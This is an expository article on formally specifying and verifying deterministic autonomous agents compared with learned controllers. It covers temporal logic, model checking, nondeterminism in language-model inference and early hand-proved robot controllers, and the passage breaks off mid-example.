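# Specifying and verifying deterministic autonomous agents, compared with learned autonomy

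## Rule-based and learned agents, and the terms used to judge them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next without a person directing each step. Driverless trains, spacecraft, robot vacuum cleaners and programs that write software are examples. Many engineered products need only trial runs and simulation before people trust them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that autonomous robots need stronger evidence, because they depend on sophisticated decision-making software and increasingly work where a mistake can hurt someone. That evidence comes from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does.

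A rule-based agent follows rules, automata or programs that people wrote and can read. A learned agent takes all or a decisive part of its choices from a model trained on data or rewards. Determinism is a separate property. A system is deterministic if the same state and input always give the same next state and output. Such a system can still act without a human operator.

### One sensor and one motor

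A small wheeled robot has a touch sensor on its front bumper and a motor that drives it forward or backward. Ten times a second, a program called the controller reads the sensor, which gives either *clear* or *contact*, and sets the motor. The environment is everything else, including the walls, the carpet, any pets, and the robot's own wheels and battery. The controller and environment form a closed loop because each motor command affects what the sensor reads next.

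Suppose the designer wants the robot to back away from whatever it hits, and to keep backing for one more tick after the bumper comes free, so that it has some room. The controller then needs a scrap of memory, a mode that is either Go or Back. Four rows make up the whole program:

| Mode | Sensor | Motor | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | clear | forward | Go |
| Go | contact | backward | Back |
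| Back | contact | backward | Back |
| Back | clear | backward | Go |

The same table is a state machine. One function, f(state, input), gives the next state, so f(Go, contact) = Back and f(Back, clear) = Go. A second function of state and input gives the motor command. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) combines the two into a single transition function. It also explains when a controller needs memory. A car at a traffic light can act on the colour alone, but a car at a junction with stop signs has to keep count of the cars that arrived before it.

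A tiny neural network can also learn to drive the robot from a recording of a person driving it by remote control for an afternoon. Its input x₁ is 1 if the sensor reads contact now, and x₂ is 1 if it read contact last time; otherwise each is 0. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and drives forward if the sum is above zero. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b until the network's commands match the driver's as often as possible. It might stop at −4.1, −3.7 and 1.9. The sum is then positive only when both inputs are 0, so the network drives exactly as the table does. But no person chose these values, and a reader can't see the rule "keep backing for one more tick" in them without computing the sum.

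Anyone can check an agent with four possible inputs by calculating its output for each one. Replacing the touch sensor with a grey-scale camera of 100 by 100 pixels makes this impractical, because there are more than 10^24,000 possible images. Rules are also hard to write for camera input, since hardly anyone could describe what a cat looks like in terms of pixels. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) says that rules are easier to inspect but someone has to work out the knowledge that goes into them, while learned models suit problems that people cannot easily put into logic but are much harder to check. Many machines will need both, for instance rules for planning and a network for vision.

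Rules can also become hard to read as engineers add to them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a simple decision-making module for a driverless car can have fewer than five states. After engineers patch it for odd cases found in testing, it may consist of three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each. That makes over 8,000 combinations, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the result almost impossible to analyse or debug.

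### Writing requirements in logic

A specification is an exact statement of the behaviour required. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. Two of its operators do most of the work: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". With ¬ for "not" and ⟹ for "if … then", the sentence "the robot never drives forward while its bumper touches something" becomes

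□(contact ⟹ ¬forward)

and "after every contact the robot eventually drives forward" becomes

□(contact ⟹ ◇forward).

The formula with ¬forward is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The formula with ◇ is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

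A log can show that a robot broke a safety property, but no finite log can refute a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later. Adding a deadline, such as "within two seconds", solves this by turning the requirement into a safety property. Safety alone is too easy to satisfy, though. Our robot would pass with its motor switched off because, as the newsletter Computer Things observes, a system that just sits there never does anything bad.

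The four-row table satisfies the safety formula in any environment, because both contact rows command backward. The liveness formula holds only if backing away eventually frees the bumper and the bumper then stays free while the robot is still backing. Such assumptions make up the environment model. If the sensor jams on *contact*, the robot reverses forever, even though the controller follows its table correctly.

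### Correct and still unfit for use

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification and the system are what people need. Luckcuck repeats the engineer Barry Boehm's phrasing of the two as questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Correctness is agreement between a system and a stated specification under stated assumptions, so it makes little sense to call a machine correct without naming both. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues caution that a formal guarantee applies to the model of the system, and to the actual machine only as far as the model matches it.

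A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how far apart correctness and fitness can be. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 came down in a thunderstorm, fast, with a tailwind and leaning to the right. Reverse thrust in mid-air is catastrophic, so the designers had locked the thrust reversers unless weight pressed on the shock absorbers of both main landing gears. In the notation above, with ∧ for "and", the rule was

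□(reverse ⟹ (weight on left ∧ weight on right)).

The right wheels touched down first. The left wheels followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later, and the reversers could not start to open until then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died.

The formula held at every moment of that landing. O'Reilly's textbook section *Reliability requirements* recounts that the inquiry showed the braking software had operated according to its specification. The liveness property "once on the ground, the reversers eventually open" also held, although the reversers opened nine seconds late. The designers had used weight on both sides to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground, and for those nine seconds the indicator was wrong. Investigators put the cause in the crew's decisions and treated the braking design as a contributing factor. But Ladkin, a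 computer scientist at Bielefeld University, suggested that there may have been a failure in specifying the requirements. Ladkin also rewrote the flight manual's description of the brakes as formal diagrams, which exposed ambiguities and gaps.

Requirements can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found that Singapore's driving handbooks advise leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, no driver can pass while obeying both rules. A driverless car could obey both by waiting behind the parked car forever, just as a switched-off robot meets its safety requirements by doing nothing.

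Predictability is how well an observer can tell in advance what a system will do. It differs from correctness, because a perfectly predictable system can still be useless. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a given use. For example, a bumper robot that is acceptable in a living room may not be acceptable in a hospital corridor. Proofs, tests and service records may each supply part of that confidence. Engineers set out the whole argument, with its evidence, in a document called an assurance case.

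### Search and proof

Model checking is verification by exhaustive search. The user supplies a finite-state model of the system and a property written in temporal logic. The program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, then steps the automaton and the model forward together, searching for a run that both allow. If no such run exists, the property holds of the model. Otherwise, the program returns the run as a counterexample, a step-by-step trace of the failure. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) report in *Model Checking* that some people use the technique just for these traces. The main obstacle is the number of states, since a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. Much of the field's research has addressed this problem, known as state explosion.

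Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Alice, a driverless car that a team at the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot car contest run by an American military research agency. One requirement was that Alice would eventually pause if the organisers sent a "pause" command, unless they had already disabled the car. The model checker found an execution in which Alice kept driving. The software read only the current command at the start of each cycle, so it could miss a "pause" that was quickly followed by a "run". The team changed the program to put every command in a queue.

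Theorem proving works by argument instead of search. The user supplies definitions of the system and its environment, a statement to prove, and usually much of the proof. For a safety property, the usual argument uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. For liveness, the user finds a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever, such as how far a wall has pushed in the robot's bumper. These arguments can cover infinitely many states at once, which is useful for machines with continuous positions and speeds. For a program, a tool can turn the annotated code into proof obligations, which are formulas that each need a proof. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), the more complex obligations still need human guidance. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) describes the manual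 work as a huge burden.

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof assistant, the software in which people write these proofs, passes every step to a small, carefully written kernel. The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what produced it, so the rest of the software does not have to be trusted. However, the kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what their author intended. If somebody has defined "mul" wrongly, a valid proof that mul x y = mul y x establishes nothing about multiplication. The Warsaw aircraft accident involved the same problem of a wrong definition.

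### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model keeps the weights it had when training ended. In the bumper robot, w₁, w₂ and b stay fixed, so f is still the same function, and a test or proof from June still concerns the same controller in December. The world may have changed by then, however. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it meets, and a frozen model cannot retrain itself in response.

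A model that keeps learning in service updates its weights by a rule of the form new weights = update(old weights, experience). The weights are then part of the state, and evidence gathered earlier may not apply to the current controller. A proof in advance would have to cover every set of weights the update could produce. Luckcuck recommends checking such systems while they run, using a runtime monitor, a separate component that compares behaviour with the specification and may intervene. Language-model agents fall somewhere in between, because their weights can be frozen while they save notes and read them back later, which makes the notes part of the state.

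### From the 1980s to 2026

Model checking dates from 1981, and within a few years researchers were applying logic to agents as well as programs. In 1986 Rodney Brooks at MIT described robots that ran on layers of simple reactive state machines, while Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked out how to derive small controllers from statements in logic. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images, appeared in 1989. But the Urban Challenge cars of 2007 still used rules to make decisions, and their behaviour modules were typically finite-state machines. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a network to steer a car directly from camera pixels, and by 2026 commercial driverless cars relied heavily on learned models.

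Language models became agents when developers let them call outside tools. ReAct, an early method from 2022, alternates reasoning steps with tool calls. Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that by May 2026 the leading models could complete tasks about fourteen hours long half of the time. They can also write proofs. Yao tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications, with up to 50 calls to the model for each. For 95.0% of them, it produced programs with machine-checked proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that Avigad and colleagues used.

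## What determinism does and does not imply

By definition, a deterministic controller repeats its behavior exactly under the same conditions. Engineers who call a controller deterministic may also mean that an operator can predict its next action or that someone could prove it safe, but the definition supports neither claim. Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay argued in 1991 that a fully deterministic machine can be autonomous, which many people doubt.

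### Dogs and chess computers

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, start from a puzzle. Chess computers could already beat all but a handful of people, yet most people would call a dog intelligent and would not say the same of the computer. Covrigaru and Lindsay think the computer lacks autonomy. A layperson might put the difference down to predictability, since the computer's behaviour is fixed and the dog's is not. They reject that answer in four steps:

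1. Animals and machines are physical systems, so their behaviour is deterministic in principle. Quantum events may be exceptions, but Covrigaru and Lindsay assume that these make no difference at the scale of a dog or a computer.
2. Research on chaos shows that even simple deterministic mechanisms can be unpredictable, so a dog's unpredictability is compatible with step 1.
3. Dogs nevertheless seem autonomous, and chess computers do not.
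4. Indeterminacy cannot explain the difference, because neither has it. Unpredictability cannot explain it either, because simple mechanisms can have that too. The explanation must lie elsewhere.

Step 1 is the easiest to attack, and Covrigaru and Lindsay concede that many scientists reject it. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, gives a reason to doubt even its wording. Lee argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and depends on what the modeller counts as input and as behaviour. Lee shows that Newton's physics allows nondeterminism and that physicists can interpret quantum physics as a deterministic model. On this view, we must choose a model of a dog before we can say whether the dog is deterministic.

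An engineer doesn't need step 1, though. One machine is enough to show that determinism and autonomy are compatible, provided that its program is deterministic and it counts as autonomous by some reasonable standard. The argument therefore depends mainly on the standard, which Covrigaru and Lindsay define in terms of goals.

### Goals that end and goals that do not

They take their definition from the AI researcher Allen Newell. If S is the set of all possible states, a goal is a pair

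G = {s_c, S_f}, where s_c ∈ S, S_f ⊆ S and s_c ∉ S_f.

Here s_c is the current state, which is not final, and S_f is a set of final states. The goal ends when the system reaches any state in S_f. Covrigaru and Lindsay call this an achievable goal. For example, when a mother asks her child to do the dishes, the current state is a full sink, and any state with all the dishes clean is final.

A butler who tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets sets a homeostatic goal. The maid may keep washing without ever finishing, because people keep using the dishes. Newell's definition doesn't cover this case, since the cabinets may already be full when the maid starts, and the job is then to keep them full. Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest adding "borderline" states in which action has to begin, but admit that this is only a patch. Temporal logic expresses the distinction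 more neatly. The child's goal is ◇clean, while the maid's is □◇clean, which means that whenever the clean dishes run out, there will eventually be some again. If the cabinets must never be empty, the maid's goal is □clean.

Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that an agent can set its own goals, as people often say an autonomous agent does, without those goals being new. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even though both options existed beforehand. The operating system UNIX acquires a new goal every time a user starts a program, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. In a deterministic system, every goal added later either comes from outside or is a step towards an existing goal, so novelty is a poor test. Covrigaru and Lindsay care instead whether the system selects among several top-level goals, which are not steps towards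 other goals, and whether some of these are homeostatic. They also list other signs of autonomy, all of which come in degrees, including robustness in a changing environment, selective attention and no need for further programming.

A chess computer has many subgoals, such as winning a queen, but only one top-level goal, which ends with the game. Covrigaru and Lindsay suspect that most people would consider a fish more autonomous, even if the computer had eyes and arms to move its own pieces. A robot vacuum cleaner does better on their goal-based test of autonomy. The rule "if the battery is below 20%, go and charge; otherwise clean" is fully deterministic, yet it selects between two homeostatic goals. This one example is enough to show that a deterministic machine can be autonomous by their test, but it also shows that the test is easy to meet. Even a thermostat that also controls humidity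 would partly meet it.

Counting goals also depends partly on interpretation. A chess program has to manage its time, but its code doesn't determine whether "never run out of time" is a second, homeostatic goal or just a step towards winning. Covrigaru and Lindsay accept this. They write that autonomy "is in the eye of the beholder", meaning that it is a property of a description of the system.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of somebody's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They are responding to a more recent position related to the 1991 one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure agency without first choosing where the system's boundary lies and which goals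 count as meaningful, since otherwise a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill.

Kagan and colleagues propose looking at the mechanism instead. Their Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but transform information by fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with the system's activity. Only Class III systems can be agents. By these definitions, neither the four-row bumper controller nor a frozen neural network would be an agent, which suggests that the test does not separate written from learned control. The result also depends on how the system is described. If the weights of a network that keeps learning count as part of its state, as they did in the previous section, then the system follows one fixed update rule and looks like Class II. Abel and colleagues make the general point that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending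 on which changes in behaviour an observer calls adaptation.

The dispute does little harm to verification, because a proof requires an exact property, not an agreed meaning of "autonomous". The 1991 argument is also limited as evidence, because Covrigaru and Lindsay did not survey anyone about dogs and chess computers, and their claims about what most people would say are plausible guesses. The argument establishes that a deterministic machine can have what people look for in an autonomous one, but it does not address whether such a machine behaves well.

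### Four properties under one word

Four things tend to run together when people talk about deterministic agents:

- The controller is deterministic if the same memory and the same input always produce the same command and the same new memory.
- The closed loop is deterministic if the controller and its environment, started in the same way, always go through the same sequence of states.
- The behaviour is foreseeable if a person can tell what will happen early enough to make use of the answer.
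- The behaviour is verifiable if somebody can show that every possible run meets a stated specification.

The bumper robot's controller is deterministic, but the closed loop it forms with any real house is unpredictable, partly because of pets and partly because of timing. If the bumper hits the wall a millisecond before a sensor reading, the robot reverses almost at once. If it hits a millisecond after, the robot keeps pushing until the next reading, nearly a tenth of a second later. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes this as a general problem. Single-threaded programs and differential equations are both deterministic models, but engineers who join software to physical machinery usually combine them in a way that loses the determinism.

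An agent can be verified even if it is not deterministic. If the robot backs away and then turns through a random angle, the formula □(contact ⟹ ¬forward) still holds, because it holds for every angle. A model checker handles such choices by following each branch, which is how engineers could analyse Remote Agent, a spacecraft control program that NASA described as "non-deterministic flight software".

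Chaos makes the opposite case, a deterministic rule whose results nobody can foresee for long. Let the designer give the robot an erratic way of moving, so that it covers more of the carpet. Its speed x, as a fraction of top speed, changes at every tick by the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x).

There is no randomness in this, but a small error in x roughly doubles at each tick, on average. An observer who knows the speed to one part in a billion loses track of it after about thirty ticks, or three seconds. Yet we can prove with a line of algebra that the robot never exceeds its top speed. If x is between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is between 0 and ¼, so the next x is between 0 and 1 too, and this holds for as long as the robot runs. A main theme of the philosopher Patrick Suppes's *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* is that determinism is separate from predictability, with the motion of three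 bodies under gravity as an example.

Whether an observer can predict the robot's speeds also depends on what information they have. With a copy of the program and the exact starting value, they could replay the speeds perfectly, but they could not do this just by watching from the sofa.

### Written rules that depend on timing

A program made entirely of readable rules can still behave differently in the same situation. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, share the robot's motor. One thread applies the four-row table. The other steers a cleaning pattern and writes "forward" ten times a second. After a contact, the motor follows whichever command came last, and the operating system's scheduler determines the order. The robot may therefore back away from the wall on one run and push against it on the next, even though people wrote every line and each thread is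 deterministic by itself.

Testing is a poor way to catch this problem, because two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways and one test run tries only one of them. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) warn in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* that even actors, a more disciplined form of concurrency than threads, allow nondeterminism unless designers constrain how they interact. This can cause behavior nobody intended and make rigorous testing harder. The remedy is to fix the order, for instance by always letting the bumper thread write last. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, describes determinism as the boundary where the designer hands control over to the implementation. The robot's designer left the order of two writes to the implementation but should have specified it.

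Lee's point about inputs also applies here. If the scheduler's choices count as an input, the two-threaded program is deterministic again, but this is little help to a tester who cannot set those choices.

### A frozen network is a function

A neural network with frozen weights is as deterministic as the bumper table, apart from some rounding effects in large models. If it receives the same image twice, it computes the same steering command both times.

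However, a camera almost never delivers the same image twice. Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, so a change in a few grey values may produce a different command. Rules have such tipping points too, but anyone who reads the vacuum cleaner's program can find the one at 20% battery. An image network's tipping points are scattered among all the images its camera could deliver, so an engineer can compute the output for any one image and still not know how the network behaves across all of them. Determinism helps with a proof because it provides one fixed function to reason about, but it doesn't make that function any smaller.

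### Language models at temperature zero

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software usually converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the token with the top score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that even the random draw is deterministic once the weights, the text so far, the drawing method, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed. An agent built on the model can also vary for reasons that no random seed controls, such as a changed web page or a tool that times out. One different token may lead to a different tool call and then to a different outcome. Researchers have measured how much whole agents vary from run to run.

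A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should be the same each time. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

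The problem comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how a tiny difference can grow into a different answer. In one of their runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two texts diverged.

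Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how the graphics processor (GPU) schedules parallel threads, which would make it the same problem as the robot's two threads. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab dispute this. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU code splits up its long sums. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user sees only one of those requests, so the batch size is effectively random to that user.

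Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds on an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another widely used server program. SGLang's deterministic version also accepts a seed, so that answers drawn at random come out the same each time. Its developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

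Batching is only one of several causes of nondeterminism. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of about nine percentage points with the usual 16-bit numbers, and zero with 32-bit numbers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition for a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and got identical bits from those layers on three generations of Nvidia GPU. They also found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date, so a test that ran past midnight compared different inputs, which looked just like a hardware fault.

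Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, then tested the deterministic modes that now ship with two servers, SGLang and vLLM. They ran each server with two versions of the code for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched bit for bit in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test. When the server cut a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. Qin and colleagues caution that these mismatches need not be bugs, since developers had made the modes for narrower purposes. Before this paper, nobody had written down what deterministic inference requires of the whole system.

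Vosti is a server built to be deterministic. Roughly, this means that two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must get bit-for-bit identical scores and tokens, up to the end of the shorter answer, whatever else the server is doing. Machine-checked proofs, 65,000 lines in total, cover the engine's 14,000 lines, and a separate tool checks the GPU routines. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

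The engine proof treats the model's arithmetic as a set of unknown functions. It shows that the server will apply the same functions to the same text, whatever those functions compute. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic but useless. An operator of Vosti can therefore replay an agent's mistake exactly, which is valuable after an accident, but has no assurance that the agent won't make a different mistake on the next prompt.

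*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variability in a model's answers is worth keeping. This has some merit for testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred random draws, a tester who looks only at the one repeatable answer will probably miss it.

### Readable structure and a prior specification

Determinism does not distinguish rule-based agents from learned ones. A rule-based program's output can vary with thread timing, and Vosti serves a learned model with exactly repeatable outputs. The four-row table and the three-weight network from the previous section are both deterministic and compute the same function, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

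The table and the network differ in how a person can reason about them. To prove □(contact ⟹ ¬forward) for the table, a reader checks that both rows for *contact* contain "backward". For the network, the reader calculates that when x₁ = 1 the sum is at most 1.9 − 4.1 = −2.2, which is below zero, so the motor never runs forward. This is hardly more work with three weights, but a network with billions of weights has nothing that corresponds to the two rows, and no obvious place to make a repair if the property fails. An engineer can correct one row of a table without changing the others, whereas retraining a network may change all of its weights.

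The other difference is that the table was written from a requirement, whereas the network was trained on a recording of someone driving the robot. If the driver had let the robot nudge the curtains, the network might have learned to do that too. That would not have counted as an error, because the only standard was to match the recording.

Neither difference is absolute. Engineers can patch a set of rules until nobody can understand it, and many programmers write rules without writing a specification. Engineers can also specify a learned controller after training if they can state the requirement in terms of its inputs. They can do this for the bumper network, and four sums are enough to check whether it meets the requirement. For a robot that must stop when its camera shows a cat, the formula would need to define "cat" in pixels.

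## Proofs by hand about small agents, 1986 to 1997

Between 1986 and 1997, a few groups of researchers stated what certain small agents had to do and proved by hand that they did it. These agents dealt with things like wet ground, a wall or a shared resource, which are much easier to describe in logic than a cat is. Such a proof covers every run of the agent, including runs that never end, but only in a world that fits the researchers' description of it.

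### Knowledge as correlation

In the 1980s, the usual plan for an intelligent machine was to have it store its beliefs as logical formulas and derive new ones as it ran. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) objected in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* that this reasoning was often far too slow for a robot that has to react continuously. Their alternative, situated-automata theory, moves the reasoning to the design stage. The finished machine contains values that the designer can interpret as facts about the world, and no formulas.

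This requires a definition of knowledge that doesn't mention stored formulas. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined it as a correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. A variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value:

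K(x, p) holds in state s if p holds in every possible state s′ with x(s′) = x(s).

Suppose the bumper robot is in a house where only walls stand at bumper height. The reading *contact* then carries the information that there is a wall ahead, and in that sense the robot knows it, although it has no symbol for "wall". If the owner gets a cat, the robot loses this knowledge even though its program and wiring haven't changed, because *contact* could now mean a cat. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) examined this notion of knowledge in *What Can Machines Know?* and found that its properties depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on what we assume about the system.

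By this definition, a machine can't know anything false, because p has to be true in a set of states that always includes the actual one. The machine also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, without having to store or derive each one. A single bit can represent infinitely many facts, as long as they are all true whenever the bit is on.

### Compiling a description of the world into a circuit

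Rosenschein and Kaelbling's program RULER turned a description of the world into a circuit that keeps track of it. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata* (1994), a page in an online survey of agent research, quotes an example from Kaelbling. The designer supplies three facts:

- Whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining.
- Whenever it is raining, the ground is wet.
- If the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out.

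The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. To complete the example, let the machine also have a light sensor that is on whenever the sun is out. It needs one bit of memory, m, where m = 1 means "the ground is wet now" and m = 0 means nothing at all. This circuit does the job:

output = rain ∨ m

next m = (rain ∨ m) ∧ ¬sun

(∨ means "or".) We can prove by induction that the ground is wet whenever m = 1. This holds at the start because m is 0. Suppose it holds at one tick and m is 1 at the next. Then at the first tick the sun sensor was off, and either it was raining or m was already 1. In both cases the ground was wet, and with no sun it stayed wet. So the claim also holds at the next tick, and by induction at every tick.

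RULER rests on a general construction of this kind:

next memory = R(S(M(input) ∩ M(memory)))

Here M maps a value to the set of situations it stands for. The intersection keeps the situations that fit both the current input and the current memory. S moves them forward one tick according to the designer's description of the world, and R picks the most specific memory value that is still true of the result. Rosenschein proved, again by induction over time, that the memory will be true at every tick if the inputs are true and the designer's description is correct.

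RULER does all the logical inference before the machine runs. It searches for proofs much as the programming language Prolog does, then writes the results out as a fixed circuit, whose depth limits how long each update can take. In the wet-ground example, each update passes through a handful of gates, however long the compiler's search took.

A bound on time is not always useful. A circuit two layers deep can compute any Boolean function, but it may need exponentially many gates, in which case Rosenschein called the constant-time result "merely academic". The compiler's task is undecidable if the language for describing the world is rich enough, so RULER accepted only a restricted language. A user could stop the compiler early and still get a correct circuit, though it tracked less. The researchers ran RULER on several small examples, mostly about tracking objects. According to the 1994 survey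 page, the limitations of the whole approach were "not well understood".

The third fact is the weakest part of the example. If somebody mops the ground dry on a cloudy day, m stays at 1 and the output is wrong until the sun comes out, even though every gate is working perfectly. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, tried to allow for facts that are only probably true, which turned out to be awkward. When facts are certain, designers can build components separately and combine the information they carry, so if one carries p and another carries q, the pair carries both. Probabilities don't combine this way. A rain sensor that is on makes rain very likely, but not once another component has detected a gardener hosing down the sensor. Rosenschein and Irani got around this by having the designer assert probability bounds that would hold whatever the other components reported.

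### Goals without a measure of progress

RULER covers only what an agent knows. Kaelbling and Rosenschein used a second language, Gapps, to specify what the agent does. The programmer supplies a top-level goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. The compiler turns these into a list of conditions paired with actions, and then into a circuit. For example, an agent whose goal is to have both a hammer and a saw goes for whichever is closer, then holds on to it while fetching the other.

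Goals can also have priorities. In another example, a robot must not crash, should get a block into a certain room and, if possible, should not bother anyone. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it drops the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing it.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein report a correctness result for the compiler: whenever one of the conditions in a compiled program is true, the action paired with it "leads to" the goal. If no condition is true, the circuit signals an error. The result is stronger when the goal is to keep something true than when it is to achieve something. For the first kind of goal, "leads to" means that the action ensures the thing will still be true at the next instant. For the second, it means only that the action is consistent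 with the goal's being achieved eventually. A robot that circled the hammer forever would meet that standard, because at every moment it might still pick the hammer up. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say they would have preferred to require progress, but they found it difficult to define progress in a way that works for every domain.

### Two hands and a jar

Ying Zhang and Alan Mackworth, at the University of British Columbia, proved progress for one particular robot at a time. Zhang and Mackworth (1992), in *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?*, describe the whole closed loop by three equations:

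x = P(u, y), u = C(x, y), y = E(x)

The state of the robot's body is x, the controller's commands are u, and the state of the environment is y. P, C and E describe how the body, the controller and the environment respond to one another over time. Zhang and Mackworth build each of them from small connected parts, such as logic gates and one-tick delays, and call the result a constraint net.

One of their two examples is a coordinator for a two-handed robot on an assembly line. The left hand picks up a jar and the right hand fits a cap on it. The hands work at their own speeds, and jars or caps may run out. The coordinator has two output bits, both 0 at the start. A change in C1 tells the left hand to pick up a jar, and a change in C2 tells the right hand to fit a cap. The hands send their requests as bits R1 and R2, and the coordinator updates its outputs as follows:

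next C1 = R1 if R1 ≠ C2, otherwise C1

next C2 = C1 if C1 ≠ R2, otherwise C2

The two actions must alternate, starting with picking up a jar. The proof uses the invariant that the left hand is empty when C1 = C2 and holds a jar when C1 ≠ C2. If C1 = C2, the next value of C2 is either C1 or C2, so C2 can't change and the right hand can't try to cap a jar that isn't there. If C1 ≠ C2, C1 can change only by taking the value of R1, which happens only when R1 ≠ C2. Since there are only two possible values, R1 must then equal C1, so C1 doesn't change and the left hand never picks up a second jar while holding one.

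This covers every sequence of requests, at any speed, in a few lines. But it is a safety property, so a coordinator that receives no jars also satisfies it.

### A robot that keeps going east

The other example has a liveness property. A small robot has to cross a maze from west to east. The maze is an unbounded plane with separate T-shaped obstacles on it, each turned in one of four directions and none longer than some maximum length L. The robot moves one grid cell at a time. It has a touch sensor and a motor for each direction, but its controller uses only the east and north sensors (SE and SN) and the east, north and south motors (ME, MN and MS). It also has one bit of memory, FF, named after the flip-flop circuit that stores it. These equations are the entire controller:

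ME = ¬SE

MN = SE ∧ ¬FF ∧ ¬SN

MS = SE ∧ FF

next FF = 1 if SN is on; 0 if both sensors are off; otherwise unchanged

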